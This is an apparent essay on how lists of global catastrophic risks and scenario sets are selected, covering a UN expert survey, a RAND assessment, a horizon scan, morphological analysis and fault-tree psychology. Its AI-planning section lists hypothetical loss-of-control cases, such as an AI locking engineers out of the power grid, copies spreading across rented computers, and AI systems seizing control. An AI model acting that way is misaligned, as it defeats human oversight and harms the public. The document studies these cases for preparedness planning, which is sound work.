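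In UN usage, a hazard is a process, phenomenon or human activity that may cause harm. How much harm it does depends on exposure (the people and buildings in its path) and vulnerability (the conditions that make them easier to harm), so a hazard is only the starting point of a scenario. Stauffer's team looked for hazards that could escalate into a global catastrophe. It adopted a common threshold for such a catastrophe, the death of 10 per cent of the world's population, though it calls this figure arbitrary. That is roughly 100 times the death toll of COVID-19.

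### How the team got from 302 to ten

The catalogue, called the Hazard Information Profiles, covers disasters of every size and has entries on pesticides as well as nuclear weapons. To narrow it down, the team reviewed publications that explicitly mention global catastrophic or existential risk, and it also consulted and surveyed experts. At an online consultation in September 2022, experts criticised the plan and helped refine the survey. The team then surveyed specialists in all eight of the catalogue's hazard types, whom it reached through expert groups linked to UNDRR, and used 254 of their responses. At a second online consultation in March 2023, experts commented on the results.

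The cut itself came from the survey. Respondents judged whether a hazard could escalate into a global or existential catastrophe, and the team calculated the share who thought so:

agreement = yes answers / (yes answers + no answers)

All 26 people who answered about international armed conflict said yes, an agreement of 100 per cent. On flash floods, 38 said yes and 39 said no, an agreement of 49 per cent. The team dropped every hazard with fewer than five responses and kept the ten with the highest agreement.

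| Hazard type | Hazards in the catalogue | Hazards in the top ten |
|---|---|---|
| Biological | 88 | Deadly pandemics; antimicrobial resistance; harmful algal blooms |
| Meteorological and hydrological | 60 | None |
| Technological | 53 | Nuclear agents and nuclear winter; radiation agents; infrastructure disruption; hazards of the internet of things |
| Geological | 35 | Volcanic gases and aerosols |
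| Chemical | 25 | None |
| Environmental | 24 | None |
| Extraterrestrial | 9 | None |
| Societal | 8 | International armed conflict; environmental degradation from conflict |

Antimicrobial resistance means that microbes evolve to survive the drugs that used to kill them. The internet of things is the network of connected devices that hospitals, banks and power companies increasingly rely on.

### What readers can check and what they cannot

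A reader who disagrees with the ten can search the catalogue for a hazard that deserved a place. Asteroid impact is an obvious candidate. The authors give it as an example of an event that could directly cause extinction, and the catalogue covers near-Earth objects, but the top ten includes nothing of the kind.

The reader cannot find out why asteroids were left off the shortlist. Fewer than five people may have answered the question, or too many may have said no. The authors give scores for only two of the 302 hazards and do not name the one that came eleventh. They also chose the top ten hazards rather than all those above a set level of agreement, so the tenth and eleventh may have had nearly the same score.

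The scoring rule is easier to dispute because the authors stated it. They call the ten the "most reported" hazards, but they ranked them by agreement. If they had counted yes answers instead, flash floods (38) would have ranked above armed conflict (26). Agreement is probably the better measure, since a count depends heavily on how many people answer each question.

But agreement is unreliable when few people answer, and five is a low minimum. If experts were evenly divided over every hazard in the catalogue, and five chosen at random rated each one, all five would say yes 1 time in 32, so about nine of the 302 hazards would reach 100 per cent by luck. The real list is surely better than that, because it includes obvious candidates such as pandemics and nuclear weapons. Harmful algal blooms are more surprising. They poison seafood and can kill fish on a large scale, but it is hard to see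 how they would kill one person in ten. A reader would need to know how many specialists rated that entry to judge it.

The level of agreement among experts also doesn't measure how dangerous a hazard is. With yes-or-no answers, a hazard that every expert considers barely able to cause a catastrophe scores 100 per cent, while one that half the experts consider very likely to cause one scores 50. A minority may also be right that a hazard can escalate, since one sound example is enough to prove it. The team also asked respondents how escalation might happen. For a hazard such as flash floods, the reasons that the 38 gave would be more informative than the fact that 39 others disagreed.

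### The catalogue and the people who answered

UNDRR and the International Science Council had compiled the catalogue to help governments reduce disaster risk in general. The team had good reason to use it, since it saved them from inventing their own list. The compilers divided biological hazards into 88 entries and societal hazards into only eight, so experts on disease voted on narrow categories and experts on war voted on broad ones. A broad category is more likely to get a yes vote because it covers more ways for things to go wrong. That may partly explain why two of the eight societal hazards reached the top ten, compared with three of the 88 biological ones.

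The ten also overlap. A single nuclear war could involve four of them: international armed conflict, nuclear winter, radiation, and environmental degradation from conflict. Antimicrobial resistance makes outbreaks harder to contain, so it belongs with pandemics, and infrastructure disruption overlaps with failures of connected devices. Merging the overlapping entries leaves about five separate dangers, namely war, disease, eruptions, algal blooms, and network failure.

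The respondents were people whom UNDRR's expert groups could reach. Many of them presumably work on disasters that happen often, which may be why flash floods drew 77 answers and armed conflict drew 26. Still, they came from governments, companies, civil society and universities, and from several regions. The literature on existential risk is much narrower. To inform the project, UNDRR and the International Science Council commissioned a review of that literature, *Existential Risk and Global Catastrophic Risk* (Sundaram and Mani, 2025), which found that the United States and Britain accounted for about 65 per cent of recent publications and Africa for 1.1 per cent.

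Stauffer's team reports that its survey results match this literature. The results match for eruptions, pandemics and nuclear winter, but the works the team cites as support do not cover algal blooms or the internet of things, so about half of the list rests mainly on the survey.

### Why climate change and AI became "drivers"

Climate change and AI were not in the catalogue, so respondents could not vote on them as they did on floods or pandemics. Respondents pointed out that both were missing. The authors added them separately as "risk drivers", climate change because it makes other hazards worse and AI because it could transform many sectors at once. They suggest that respondents noticed the omissions because each combines many hazards, or because both are still emerging. They propose considering both when UNDRR updates the catalogue.

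This treatment makes sense for climate change because the catalogue already lists floods and storms, which would overlap with a climate change entry. But the survey also shows that a catalogue of separate hazards can miss their combined effect. Respondents disagreed widely about the environmental hazards, none of which reached the top ten. The authors think people may have named climate change as missing because it worsens most of those hazards at once. An expert can reasonably doubt that any one of them would cause a global catastrophe and still expect one if they all got worse together.

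Separate status is harder to defend for AI, which the authors describe as an existential risk "in and of itself". That description fits their definition of a hazard. They also include antimicrobial resistance among the ten, although it acts much like a driver, doing its damage largely by making infections harder to treat. AI therefore seems to be treated separately mostly because it is missing from a catalogue that UNDRR published in 2021. Citing the result as "ten hazards out of 302" leaves out the two dangers that the authors consider the most transformative, neither of which has an agreement score to compare with the rest.

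### From ten hazards to ten shared characteristics

The authors use the ten hazards, which they say are not exhaustive, to work out what escalating hazards have in common. They list ten characteristics, such as exponential growth, global reach, damage that cascades from one sector to another, and the ability to overwhelm emergency services. They expect unknown future hazards to share these characteristics, so they think governments could prepare for dangers nobody has predicted. If that is right, it matters less whether the list is complete.

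The team worked out what the escalating hazards share without checking whether the other 292 lack it, which is the same weakness Geddes found in studies of fast-growing countries. Some of the 292 probably share it too. The team illustrates the difficulties for governments with disasters that never became global catastrophes. Hurricane Katrina overwhelmed local, state and federal responders. The West African Ebola outbreak of 2014 to 2016 grew faster than health authorities could react and killed more than 11,000 people. So rapid growth and overwhelmed responders are not enough to distinguish the hazards that escalate from those that do not. Global reach is a better marker, but only because a global catastrophe has global reach by definition.

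For a proper test, researchers who had not seen the survey results could score all 302 hazards in the published catalogue on the ten characteristics, then check whether the experts had picked the ones with high scores.

### Who chose the six hazards in RAND's 2024 assessment?

In *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment*, Willis, Narayanan and colleagues (2024) studied six hazards for the American government, which they say were identified in the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022. They worked at a research centre that RAND runs for the Department of Homeland Security.

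The Act, now codified in Title 6 of the U.S. Code (*Domestic Security*), defines global catastrophic threats and then gives a non-exhaustive list of "examples" made up of the first five dangers in the table below and threats from "emerging technologies". Sundaram and Mani note that the criteria for selecting these examples remain unclear. The same examples had appeared in a Senate bill that defined the threats more narrowly, by destruction or significant harm on a global scale or by extinction. In the final Act, Congress widened the definition to include the systemic failure of critical infrastructure but kept the old examples.

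| Example in the Act | What RAND assessed |
|---|---|
| Severe global pandemics | Natural and engineered pandemics |
| Nuclear war | Nuclear war |
| Asteroid and comet impacts | Asteroid and comet impacts |
| Supervolcanoes | Supervolcanoes |
| Sudden and severe changes to the climate | Rapid and severe climate change |
| Emerging technologies | AI, with synthetic biology placed under pandemics |

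Congress supplied the examples, but the agencies that commissioned the assessment, and RAND in accepting the work, turned them into a fixed list. In a later section of the U.S. Code, Congress requires the Secretary of Homeland Security to consult experts regularly on the same six subjects, so the list influences who gives advice as well as what they discuss. The Department's science directorate and the Federal Emergency Management Agency then asked RAND's centre for an assessment focused on six hazards. By then, AI had replaced emerging technologies.

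The Act also seems to have asked for a wider search. According to PolicyRisk's *Title 6, Domestic Security*, a summary of the law, the report to Congress must contain a full list of possible threats, even unlikely ones. Willis and colleagues describe this task as identifying scenarios, including very unlikely ones, "associated with the assessed threats and hazards", which limits the search to the six hazards. A severe solar storm, which could disable power grids and communications, arguably fits the Act's wider definition. Willis and colleagues use solar storms to illustrate options for managing a risk, but do not assess them as a seventh hazard.

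They searched systematically for evidence on the six hazards, using keyword searches in several research databases, and published the queries. But they searched only for literature on the assigned hazards, so they were unlikely to find others. Readers can check how they found their evidence about supervolcanoes, but not why the list includes supervolcanoes and omits solar storms.

An advantage of a sponsor's list is that researchers cannot simply pick the hazards they know best. RAND had to find between one and three people for each hazard, including an asteroid specialist. What researchers learn can still influence what they study next. Emily Lathrop worked on the AI part of the assessment and Alvin Moon on nuclear war, and both later co-wrote RAND's 2025 study of routes to extinction. The sponsor may also choose hazards for reasons that have little to do with danger. Officials need hazards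 that some agency can handle, and the Act names NASA and the Geological Survey among the bodies to involve. Choosing such hazards makes the assessment more useful to officials, but they are likely to overlook a danger that no agency is responsible for.

Willis and colleagues conclude that global catastrophic risk as a whole has been rising and will probably keep rising for the next decade. They expect two of the six risks they assessed, eruptions and impacts, to stay constant or fall. The other four appear to be growing because of human activity, though they are very unsure how far this holds for AI. The assessment contains no evidence about dangers outside these six, so the overall risk could still be falling if some other large danger were shrinking quickly. It is hard to think of one, so the conclusion is plausible.

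### Fifteen risks that scientists thought others had neglected

In *A Horizon Scan of Global Catastrophic Risks*, Dal Prá and colleagues (2024) looked for risks that the usual lists omit. A horizon scan is a structured search for emerging problems. Jehn, one of 32 scientists who submitted issues, describes the process in *What could go wrong?* (2025). The scientists submitted 96 global issues that they thought were "flying under the radar", then cut them to the 15 that a majority considered most important.

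Five of the 15 concern climate change or attempts to control it. One is termination shock, the rapid warming that would follow if people cooled the planet by spraying particles into the upper atmosphere and then had to stop. Three have AI in their titles: its use in nuclear weapons systems, its part in a biological arms race, and its effect on people's ability to tell truth from falsehood. Others include governments too indebted and distrusted to respond to a crisis, a chain of satellite collisions that makes low orbits unusable, and the destruction of ports or other hubs on which world trade depends.

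The people who chose the 15 had also written the candidate list, so a risk that none of the 32 thought of could not be among the 15. Stauffer's respondents at least had a list that other people had compiled. But a panel that writes its own list can include things that no catalogue lists yet, and AI needed no special treatment here.

The number 15 probably comes from the horizon-scan format. *A horizon scan of global biological conservation issues for 2024*, by Bennett, Brotherton and colleagues, describes how 31 scientists and practitioners also submitted 96 topics and ended with 15. The 2026 edition has 15 as well, according to BES-Net's *a horizon scan of biological conservation issues for 2026*, which credits William Sutherland, a co-author of the catastrophe scan, as one of the conservation scans' long-standing leaders. There may therefore be no large drop in importance between the fifteenth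 issue and the sixteenth.

### Why the three lists differ

| Danger | UN shortlist | RAND's assessment | Horizon scan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asteroid or comet impact | Not in the top ten | Included | Absent |
| Volcanic eruption | In the top ten | Included | Absent |
| Natural pandemic | In the top ten | Included | Absent |
| Engineered pathogen | Part of pandemics | Part of pandemics | AI in a biological arms race |
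| Nuclear war | In the top ten | Included | AI in nuclear weapons systems |
| Climate change | Driver | Included | Five issues |
| AI | Driver | Included | Named in three issues |
| Failure of infrastructure or trade | Two entries in the top ten | No separate assessment | Satellite collisions, trade hubs and food systems |

All three groups were looking for global catastrophes, and they published within about a year of one another. Much of the disagreement in the table comes from their selection rules. The clearest case is the natural pandemic. The scientists on the horizon scan were looking for neglected risks, and after COVID-19 a pandemic hardly counted as one, so they could leave it out without thinking it harmless. They included nuclear war only in combination with AI, which made it new enough.

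Dangers are therefore missing from each list for different reasons. One missing from the horizon scan may be too well known, one missing from RAND's assessment was not part of the assignment, and one missing from the UN's ten may have failed the vote, attracted too few voters or never been in the catalogue. It is therefore a mistake to rank dangers by how many of the lists they appear on. An engineered pathogen appears on three and a natural pandemic on two, only because the horizon scan selected for novelty.

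Two lists may use the same word for different hazards. For the UN list, Stauffer's team considers volcanic eruptions of magnitude 7 or more and puts the chance of one at 1 in 6 per century. RAND's supervolcanoes start at magnitude 8 and erupt about once every 15,000 years, or a chance of about 1 in 150 per century. An eruption that fits the UN definition is therefore about 25 times as likely, and the typical one is much smaller.

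Jehn observes that humans cause all the risks in the horizon scan. The selection rule probably explains much of this, because supervolcanoes and asteroids have been on the standard lists for years and nobody would propose them as overlooked. RAND's assessment is better evidence for the same view, since it includes natural hazards and estimates how often they happen. It estimates that an asteroid large enough to devastate the whole world hits about once every 10 million years, which is a 1 in 100,000 chance per century. The estimates it collected for the probability of nuclear war this century range from negligible to more than 80 per cent.

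## Scenario sets designed to differ from one another

The UN shortlist of ten hazards includes four that could all occur in one nuclear war, because respondents judged each hazard separately. A team can avoid such overlaps by choosing scenarios for their differences, as in the diverse-case strategy from the social sciences. Seeve and Vilkkumaa (2022), in *Identifying and visualizing a diverse set of plausible scenarios for strategic planning*, report that most writers on the subject agree that each scenario should be internally consistent and that the set should span different futures instead of varying one theme. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* includes three of its AI risks partly because they combine the dimensions of risk in distinct ways and partly because people increasingly regard them as credible threats.

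A team that wants different scenarios has to decide which differences matter. A war and a pandemic have different causes, but both can close ports, so a planner who worries about food imports may treat them as nearly the same. Morphological analysis lets a team make these decisions openly.

### How morphological analysis works

The astronomer Fritz Zwicky proposed the general form of the method. Johansen (2018), in *Scenario modelling with morphological analysis*, demonstrates it with a scenario set that a group of experts built for Norway's chief of defence. It has five steps:

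1. State the problem. The group asked what security threats Norway could face from abroad.
2. Name the dimensions on which the answers can differ, and list the values of each. The group chose the actor (such as a state or an individual), the goal, the method and the means.
3. Form every combination. Four actors, four goals, eight methods and six kinds of means give 4 × 4 × 8 × 6 = 768 combinations.
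4. Strike out the combinations that contradict themselves or could not happen.
5. Choose from those that remain.

For the fourth step, the group had to check only 176 pairs of values, not all 768 combinations. Ritchey (2015) explains in *Principles of Cross-Consistency Assessment in General Morphological Modelling* that checking pairs is enough because two incompatible values rule out every combination that contains both. For example, if an individual cannot field a large military force, that eliminates 32 of the Norwegian combinations. The group merged the twelve combinations that remained after all the checks into six classes: strategic attack, limited attack, coercive diplomacy, terrorist attack, criminality and peacetime military operations.

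A single judgement can remove a large part of the list. The group decided that no state could take control of the whole of Norway. It thought that only Russia might want to, and that Russia lacked the capacity, given how long it would need to build up its forces and what NATO could do in the meantime. Regime change requires full control, so the judgement also ruled out the quarter of the 768 combinations that have regime change as a goal. If NATO broke up, the group would have to reconsider those combinations. Johansen reports the judgement so that readers can dispute it, and he counts this audit trail among the method's main advantages. He also recommends repeating the analysis with different judgements to see how the result changes.

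Ritchey distinguishes three grounds for striking out a pair of values. The values may contradict each other logically, as when a plan for bomb shelters serves only the largest cities and also gives everybody the same quality of shelter. They may conflict with what people know about the world, for example that nobody can yet prevent an earthquake. Or people may consider the combination wrong or unwise. This third ground suits someone designing a policy, but a planner who applies it to a list of catastrophes removes the cases he needs. Ritchey warns against disguising one ground as another and asks teams to record their reasons as they go.

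According to Ritchey, between 1 and 10 per cent of the combinations usually survive the consistency check, and Norway's twelve are 1.6 per cent. The share is often much larger in models of the distant future, because developments decades away are hard to rule out. A team that cuts a long-range list to a handful using consistency alone has probably been too confident about what cannot happen.

### Eight ways to lose control of an AI

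Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, used the method to identify the capabilities governments would need in an AI crisis. They wanted to avoid the imbalance of an earlier American set, in which 12 of 15 national planning scenarios concerned terrorism, which skewed the resulting list of capabilities towards it.

The researchers chose four classes of scenario that the literature treats as particularly worrying: loss of control, concentration of power, AI combined with biology, and AI combined with cyberattacks. Like RAND's three routes, these classes were therefore chosen for their reputation. Within each class, the researchers varied the scenarios along three axes from a list of six, with two values per axis.

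| Axis | What it separates | Classes that use it |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | Somebody aims at the outcome, or nobody does | Power, biology, cyber |
| Concentration | Few people have the AI, or many do | Loss of control, biology, cyber |
| Legitimacy | The user has authority to use the AI for this purpose, or does not | Power, biology |
| Autonomy | The AI takes the decisive step alone, or a person approves it | Power, cyber |
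| Harm type | The harm is tangible or intangible | Loss of control |
| Recursive self-improvement | AI has begun to improve itself repeatedly, or has not | Loss of control |

Three axes with two values each give eight combinations, which the next table lists for loss of control. The blackout and email assistant examples come from Apollo Research's twelve scenarios, and the other examples are invented.

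| Who has the AI | Harm | Self-improvement | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few | Tangible | Yes | A company's in-house AI improves itself and seizes robot factories |
| Few | Tangible | No | AI systems that run the power grid impose blackouts and lock out the engineers |
| Few | Intangible | Yes | A self-improved AI advises ministers, who can no longer tell whether its advice is honest |
| Few | Intangible | No | Judges come to rely on one court system's AI, and nobody can explain its rulings |
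| Many | Tangible | Yes | Copies of a self-improving AI spread across rented computers and shut down hospitals |
| Many | Tangible | No | Thousands of firms' purchasing agents set off a food shortage together |
| Many | Intangible | Yes | Public AI systems improve one another until people no longer understand their own technology |
| Many | Intangible | No | Email assistants make millions of people distrust one another |

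Apollo required every scenario to have a price, which made intangible harms easy to leave out. Mengesha and colleagues give these harms half of the cells in their grid, so a team cannot drop them without leaving visible gaps. Their selection still favours dramatic events, because they chose scenarios with a clear trigger or tangible harm where possible, and preferred the more severe ones when several fitted the same cell.

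The researchers fixed the axes beforehand, so they could not adjust them to suit scenarios they already liked. They do not explain why they chose a particular three of the six axes for each class, out of 20 possible combinations. Some of the choices probably follow from the class itself. For example, the concentration axis would do little to distinguish scenarios about the concentration of power. Leaving intent out of the loss-of-control class is more questionable, because no cell is then reserved for a person who deliberately sets an AI loose.

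Eight cells in each of four classes make 32 scenarios, all from published sources. Elsewhere the paper gives totals of 28 and 29 and doesn't explain the difference. If three or four cells stayed empty, a reader would want to know which ones, and whether those combinations are impossible or nobody has written about them yet.

### What governments would need in these scenarios

Mengesha and colleagues then listed 65 government capabilities, each an action applied to a target, such as cutting off an AI system that is already in use. For each scenario, a rater judges whether the capability applies, whether a competent government could field it in time without special preparation, and whether anything could replace it. The rater also scores its effectiveness and side effects from 1 to 3.

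A government can then score each capability by the share of scenarios in which it counts, using whatever rule it prefers for what counts. Under a "no-regret" rule, a capability counts in a scenario if it helps at least partly and does no severe harm. Under a stricter rule, it counts only if it changes the course of the crisis.

The team had time to rate only 13 of the 65 capabilities, at most twice each, and treats the results as tentative. Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked highest under every rule except the stricter one. Under that rule, mobilising institutions was decisive in only 4 per cent of the scenarios, compared with 32 per cent for containing an AI already in use. Some loss-of-control scenarios required 12 of the 13 capabilities at once, so a government that lacked any one of those 12 might fail.

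The researchers suggest, based on the first of these results, that a government could improve coordination before it has agreed on how likely each danger is. It could name a lead institution for each kind of crisis now, which costs little. The advice is sensible, but it hardly depends on the ratings, because most crises need someone in charge.

They also found that what scenarios required varied about as much within a class as between classes. They take this as support for collecting scenarios by axes. But they had chosen the scenarios in each class to be as different as possible, which increases the variation within classes and may explain part of the result.

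### From 512 combinations to five stories about AI

The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, used morphological analysis to develop the five scenarios of *Advanced AI: Possible Futures*, which it completed in April 2025. It began with 25 factors that could change major decisions about AI and kept nine that were as independent of one another as possible. It dropped factors it considered mainly causes or effects of the others, such as job losses, which depend largely on how autonomous AI becomes.

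The team turned the nine factors into yes-or-no questions, such as whether AI speeds up AI research at least threefold and whether the major powers have signed a binding safety agreement. Nine such questions have 2⁹ = 512 possible sets of answers. The team then struck out pairs and triplets of answers that it found inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant. It describes four exclusions:

- A developer at least a year ahead of all its rivals, a narrow American lead over China and no international agreement. The team thought that these could not all be true together.
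- An escalating AI race between the American and Chinese governments without automated AI research. The team found this unrealistic.
- Unsolved alignment (the problem of making AI share its developers' goals) without automated AI research. The team considered the danger less critical in that case.
- Powerful open-weight models, which anybody can download, without large-scale misuse. The team did not think this unlikely, but found misuse more relevant to policy and wanted to keep the number of scenarios manageable.

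Together, these exclusions leave 210 of the 512 combinations. The team reduced these to about ten storylines by grouping similar combinations and deciding which groups were indispensable. It wanted no more than ten, to avoid overwhelming readers.

Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* presents five stories with two endings each. Twenty experts, none with a direct industry affiliation, commented on the drafts, and the team revised the stories in response. The team had assumed that an arms race would end in war, but after hearing the view that rivalry could also last for years without war, it wrote both endings. It also changed an ending of another story after Chinese developers released competitive open models.

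| Story | How it begins | Endings |
|---|---|---|
| Plateau | AI reaches technical limits | AI becomes cheap and useful; or open models fuel a wave of cyberattacks |
| Big AI | A few companies dominate | AI agents drive economic growth; or the companies become too powerful for governments to challenge |
| Diplomacy | A major AI incident slows development | Progress under licence; or an unstable pause |
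| Arms Race | The United States and China compete | War; or lasting rivalry between several powers |
| Take-off | AI takes over AI research | Abundance, with people still partly in charge; or AI systems seize control |

The paired endings allow a comparison with cases that start the same way and end better, which studies of catastrophe usually lack. In Plateau, the endings diverge when a huge training run either disappoints or succeeds. Since the writers invented both outcomes, the comparison shows only what they believe makes the difference.

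The exclusions affect what readers can learn from the set. The team removed the combinations in which powerful open models do not lead to serious misuse, so the two stories in which they do are not evidence that misuse is the normal result, though a reader could easily take them that way. The third exclusion also removes much the same possibilities that Mengesha and colleagues, using the same method, chose to include. They reserve half of their loss-of-control cells for AI that has not begun to improve itself.

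Another team could reproduce the 512 combinations but probably not the five stories. The Centre acknowledges this, describing its approach as a blend of structured tools, expert judgement and practical constraints (some experts it wanted had no time to take part), and says it may not be practical for other studies. By this account, the selection starts out purposive and relies increasingly on judgement and convenience towards the end.

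### What a grid reveals, and what it leaves hidden

Morphological analysis is most useful for finding gaps along dimensions that a team has named. If RAND's researchers had placed their three routes to extinction on an axis for intent, all three would have fallen on the same side, and the empty side would have been hard to overlook. *Systematic exploration of scenario spaces* identifies two common faults in scenario sets. Some sets contain only scenarios close to business as usual, and others mix mild and extreme scenarios arbitrarily. A grid makes both faults easier to detect.

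A team can also use a grid to choose a small set. Suppose it has time for only four of the eight loss-of-control scenarios. If it chooses the robot factories, the courts, the food shortage and the public AI systems that nobody understands, any two of them differ on exactly two axes. For any two axes, each of the four combinations appears once. The team would miss only effects that depend on all three axes together. For larger problems, Steinmann, Verstegen and colleagues (2025) use optimisation in *Scenario search* to find scenarios that are diverse, plausible and comprehensive.

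However, optimisation cannot add a dimension that nobody named. For example, none of the six axes in the crisis study concerns speed, so one scenario could unfold over an afternoon and another in the same cell over ten years. That difference matters a great deal to a government that has to respond in time. The axes also do not record where the computers are, although Mengesha and colleagues note that a country can more easily cut off computing power on its own territory. They accept that "a different team would draw a different space". Johansen likewise writes that a team can never be certain its dimensions cover every scenario.

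Dropping a dimension because it causes others can also hide effects that the remaining dimensions don't cover. The Centre left out a global economic crisis mainly because its effect would be to make it harder for AI developers to raise money. But a recession would also leave governments with less to spend on responding to an AI disaster, and none of the nine remaining factors covers that.

Researchers could look for a missing dimension by putting two scenarios in every cell and comparing what they require. If the afternoon crisis and the ten-year crisis call for different preparations, something other than the named axes must separate them. Mengesha and colleagues cannot make this comparison because they put only one scenario in each cell. Doubling the number of scenarios would also double the number of ratings, and expert time was already the limiting factor.

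### Do planners need a representative set?

Neither team weighted its scenarios by probability. The Centre considered doing so but preferred to help policymakers appreciate each possibility. Mengesha and colleagues wanted to avoid the predictions that weighting would require.

If scenarios are not weighted by probability, the share in which a capability helps is not the probability that it will be useful. Suppose one capability helps in six of eight scenarios and another helps only in the other two, so they score 75 and 25 per cent. If those two scenarios account for 90 per cent of the probability, the second capability is nine times as likely to be useful as the first. Mengesha and colleagues concede that unweighted scoring is not neutral, because the mix of scenarios in the set then determines the weights.

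The same limit applies to the Centre's takeaway that AI futures without disruption are "unlikely". Its five stories cannot support this claim, because the Centre chose them for their variety and did not say how likely each one was. The claim depends on a separate argument that existing AI is already enough to change work and culture.

The best reply to this criticism is that planners do not know which circumstances they will face, so they need preparations that work in very different ones, not a representative average. Johansen holds that a scenario belongs in a planning set if it might happen, whatever its probability, and that planning for capabilities requires a diverse set. Mengesha and colleagues cite pandemic influenza, which topped the British government's risk register from 2008 to 2020. The preparations did not allow for the spread of COVID-19 by people without symptoms. A grid that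 separated diseases by whether people spread them before feeling ill would have had a cell for such a virus, but only if somebody had thought of that distinction.

The reply is fully convincing for preparations that help in every scenario, since they score 100 per cent under any set of weights. It also holds when one preparation helps in every scenario where another does, and in others too. RAND looks for investments of this kind, asking in *Planning and Preparedness* which "no regret" investments would benefit societies even if a new risk never materialised. But Mengesha and colleagues expect a broad set of scenarios to call for more capabilities than a government can afford. To choose between two capabilities that help in different scenarios, a government has to consider how likely those scenarios are, or at least how much worse one would be than the other.

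Even a plan that succeeds in every cell may fail somewhere in between. A government might plan to screen travellers for fever and fund vaccine research, and test this plan against a virus that makes people ill within hours and one that takes ten years to do so. Screening would stop the first, and researchers would have time to make a vaccine against the second. A virus that spreads for two weeks before causing symptoms could defeat both measures, but an axis with only "fast" and "slow" leaves it out.

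*Tactical and operational exploratory modeling for AI*, a post on LessWrong, compares conventional planning to preparing a whole game of Othello around the opponent's most likely moves and then facing a less likely one. It argues that AI governance is too complex for traditional scenario planning to come close to comprehensive robustness. It recommends exploratory modelling, in which researchers run a computer model many times under different assumptions to find the conditions in which a plan fails. They could try every incubation period from an hour to ten years and would find the two-week virus. But they need a model that describes the catastrophe well enough to be worth running, and they still have to choose its variables.

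## Whether people notice what a short list leaves out

A team that builds a grid of scenarios can see which cells it left empty, but readers usually see only the finished scenarios and have to judge for themselves how much danger lies outside them. Some of the best-known evidence on how well people do this comes from an experiment about why a car might not start.

### A list of car faults with branches missing

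In *Fault Trees*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) gave people a fault tree, a diagram engineers use to sort the things that could go wrong with a system into branches. The full version had seven branches: too little battery charge, a defective starting system, a defective ignition system, a defective fuel system, other engine problems, vandalism, and "all other problems". Each branch listed several more specific causes.

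One group of experienced mechanics looked at the full tree, imagined 100 cases in which a car would not start, and estimated how many belonged to each branch. A second group did the same with a tree that lacked three of the branches. Because removing a branch from a diagram does not make the fault any rarer, the second group should have counted all the cases from the missing branches under "all other problems".

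The table gives an example with invented figures, in which the first group assigns 10 cases to "all other problems" and 40 to the three branches that the second group will not see.

| Branches | Full tree | Short tree, if people allow for everything missing | Short tree, if they allow for half of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The three named branches on both trees | 50 | 50 | 70 |
| The three branches missing from the short tree | 40 | Not shown | Not shown |
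| All other problems | 10 | 50 | 30 |

When a list of car faults left some out, mechanics raised their figure for "all other problems" only about half as much as they should have. Students, who knew less about cars, allowed for much less of what was missing. People assigned the leftover cases to the faults still listed, so a flat battery seemed more common when the list omitted ignition faults.

Fischhoff and colleagues also found that adding detail to the whole tree or to some of its branches had only small effects. Dividing one branch into two made that kind of fault seem more important. Readers of the UN shortlist may similarly overestimate the importance of nuclear war, because four of the ten entries could involve it.

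The experiment compares the two groups with each other, not with repair records, so it cannot show which group was closer to the truth. The people with the full tree may have been wrong too. The experiment does show that people's estimates for the same faults depend on how the diagram is drawn.

### The dispute over the explanation

Later psychologists accepted the effect but disagreed about its cause. Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *WHERE IS THE FAULT IN FAULT-TREES*, tested three explanations, which they called availability, ambiguity and credibility.

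Availability means that people judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. A mechanic who doesn't see the word "ignition" may not think of worn spark plugs. If so, he has made a mistake that he would correct if somebody reminded him.

Ambiguity here means that the boundaries between branches are unclear. The mechanic may remember the spark plugs but count them under "other engine problems", because that branch now seems the best place for them. Hirt and Castellan argued in 1988 that people redefine the remaining categories in this way. If they are right, the experiment overstates how much people forget, since some of the missing cases are still counted under another heading.

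Credibility means trust in whoever drew the tree. People may assume that an expert would have included every important cause, so anything absent must be rare. That assumption is often sensible, but it was wrong here because the researchers had deliberately removed common faults.

To distinguish the three explanations, Russo and Kolzow varied how believable the cover story was and separately recorded which causes people could think of. If trust were the main reason, people given a less believable story should have assigned more to "all other problems". If memory were the main reason, the story should have made little difference.

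*Subjective probability assessment in decision analysis* (Fox and Clemen, 2005) discusses another possible explanation, a bias towards the "ignorance prior", which gives every category the same probability. Someone who starts from equal shares and adjusts them too little will give answers that depend on the number of categories. "All other problems" starts at 14 per cent with seven branches and 25 per cent with four, whether the three missing branches cover common faults or very rare ones. People could make this error without forgetting any cause or trusting anybody.

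The explanations can all be partly true, and the original experiment cannot distinguish between them. The distinction matters for catastrophe reports because the remedies differ. A warning that the list is incomplete should help readers who trusted it too much, but does little for readers who cannot think of anything to add.

### Support theory

The psychologists Tversky and Koehler put forward a general account of such effects in *Support Theory* (1994). They proposed that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, and not to the events themselves, so two descriptions of the same event can receive different probabilities. Each description has a degree of support, written s, which is the strength of the evidence that comes to mind for it. The judged probability that A is true rather than B is then A's share of the support:

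P(A rather than B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

Suppose that H is a broad description that covers two narrower ones, H₁ and H₂, which do not overlap. The theory holds that

s(H) ≤ s(H₁ or H₂) ≤ s(H₁) + s(H₂)

Unpacking means replacing a broad description with a list of its parts. Under the first inequality, naming the parts generally adds support, and under the second, judging each part separately adds more. For example, people give a higher probability to "homicide by an acquaintance or by a stranger" than to "homicide", although every killer is one or the other.

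In an invented example, someone who has read a report on war, pandemics and eruptions estimates the chance that the next global catastrophe will be something else. If the three have a combined support of 8 and "something else" has 2, she puts that chance at 2/10, or 20 per cent. If the report had mentioned "a solar storm, a crop disease, a failure of computer networks or anything else", the support might have been 4, and her answer 4/12, or 33 per cent. If she had considered those four possibilities one at a time, with supports of 1.5, 1.5, 1 and 1, the total would have been 5, and her answer 5/13, or 38 per cent. The actual risks are the same in all three cases.

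The second inequality may also explain why adding detail to the fault tree made very little difference, while dividing a branch had a larger effect. People judge the parts of a branch separately when it is divided, but not when the parts are only named under it.

Readers might take the mention of solar storms as a hint from the author that such storms are likely, which would be a good reason to raise their estimate. Tversky and Koehler tested this by asking people to take the last digit of their telephone number and estimate what percentage of couples have that many children. A telephone number contains no hint about family size, yet the estimates for the different digits added up to more than 100 per cent.

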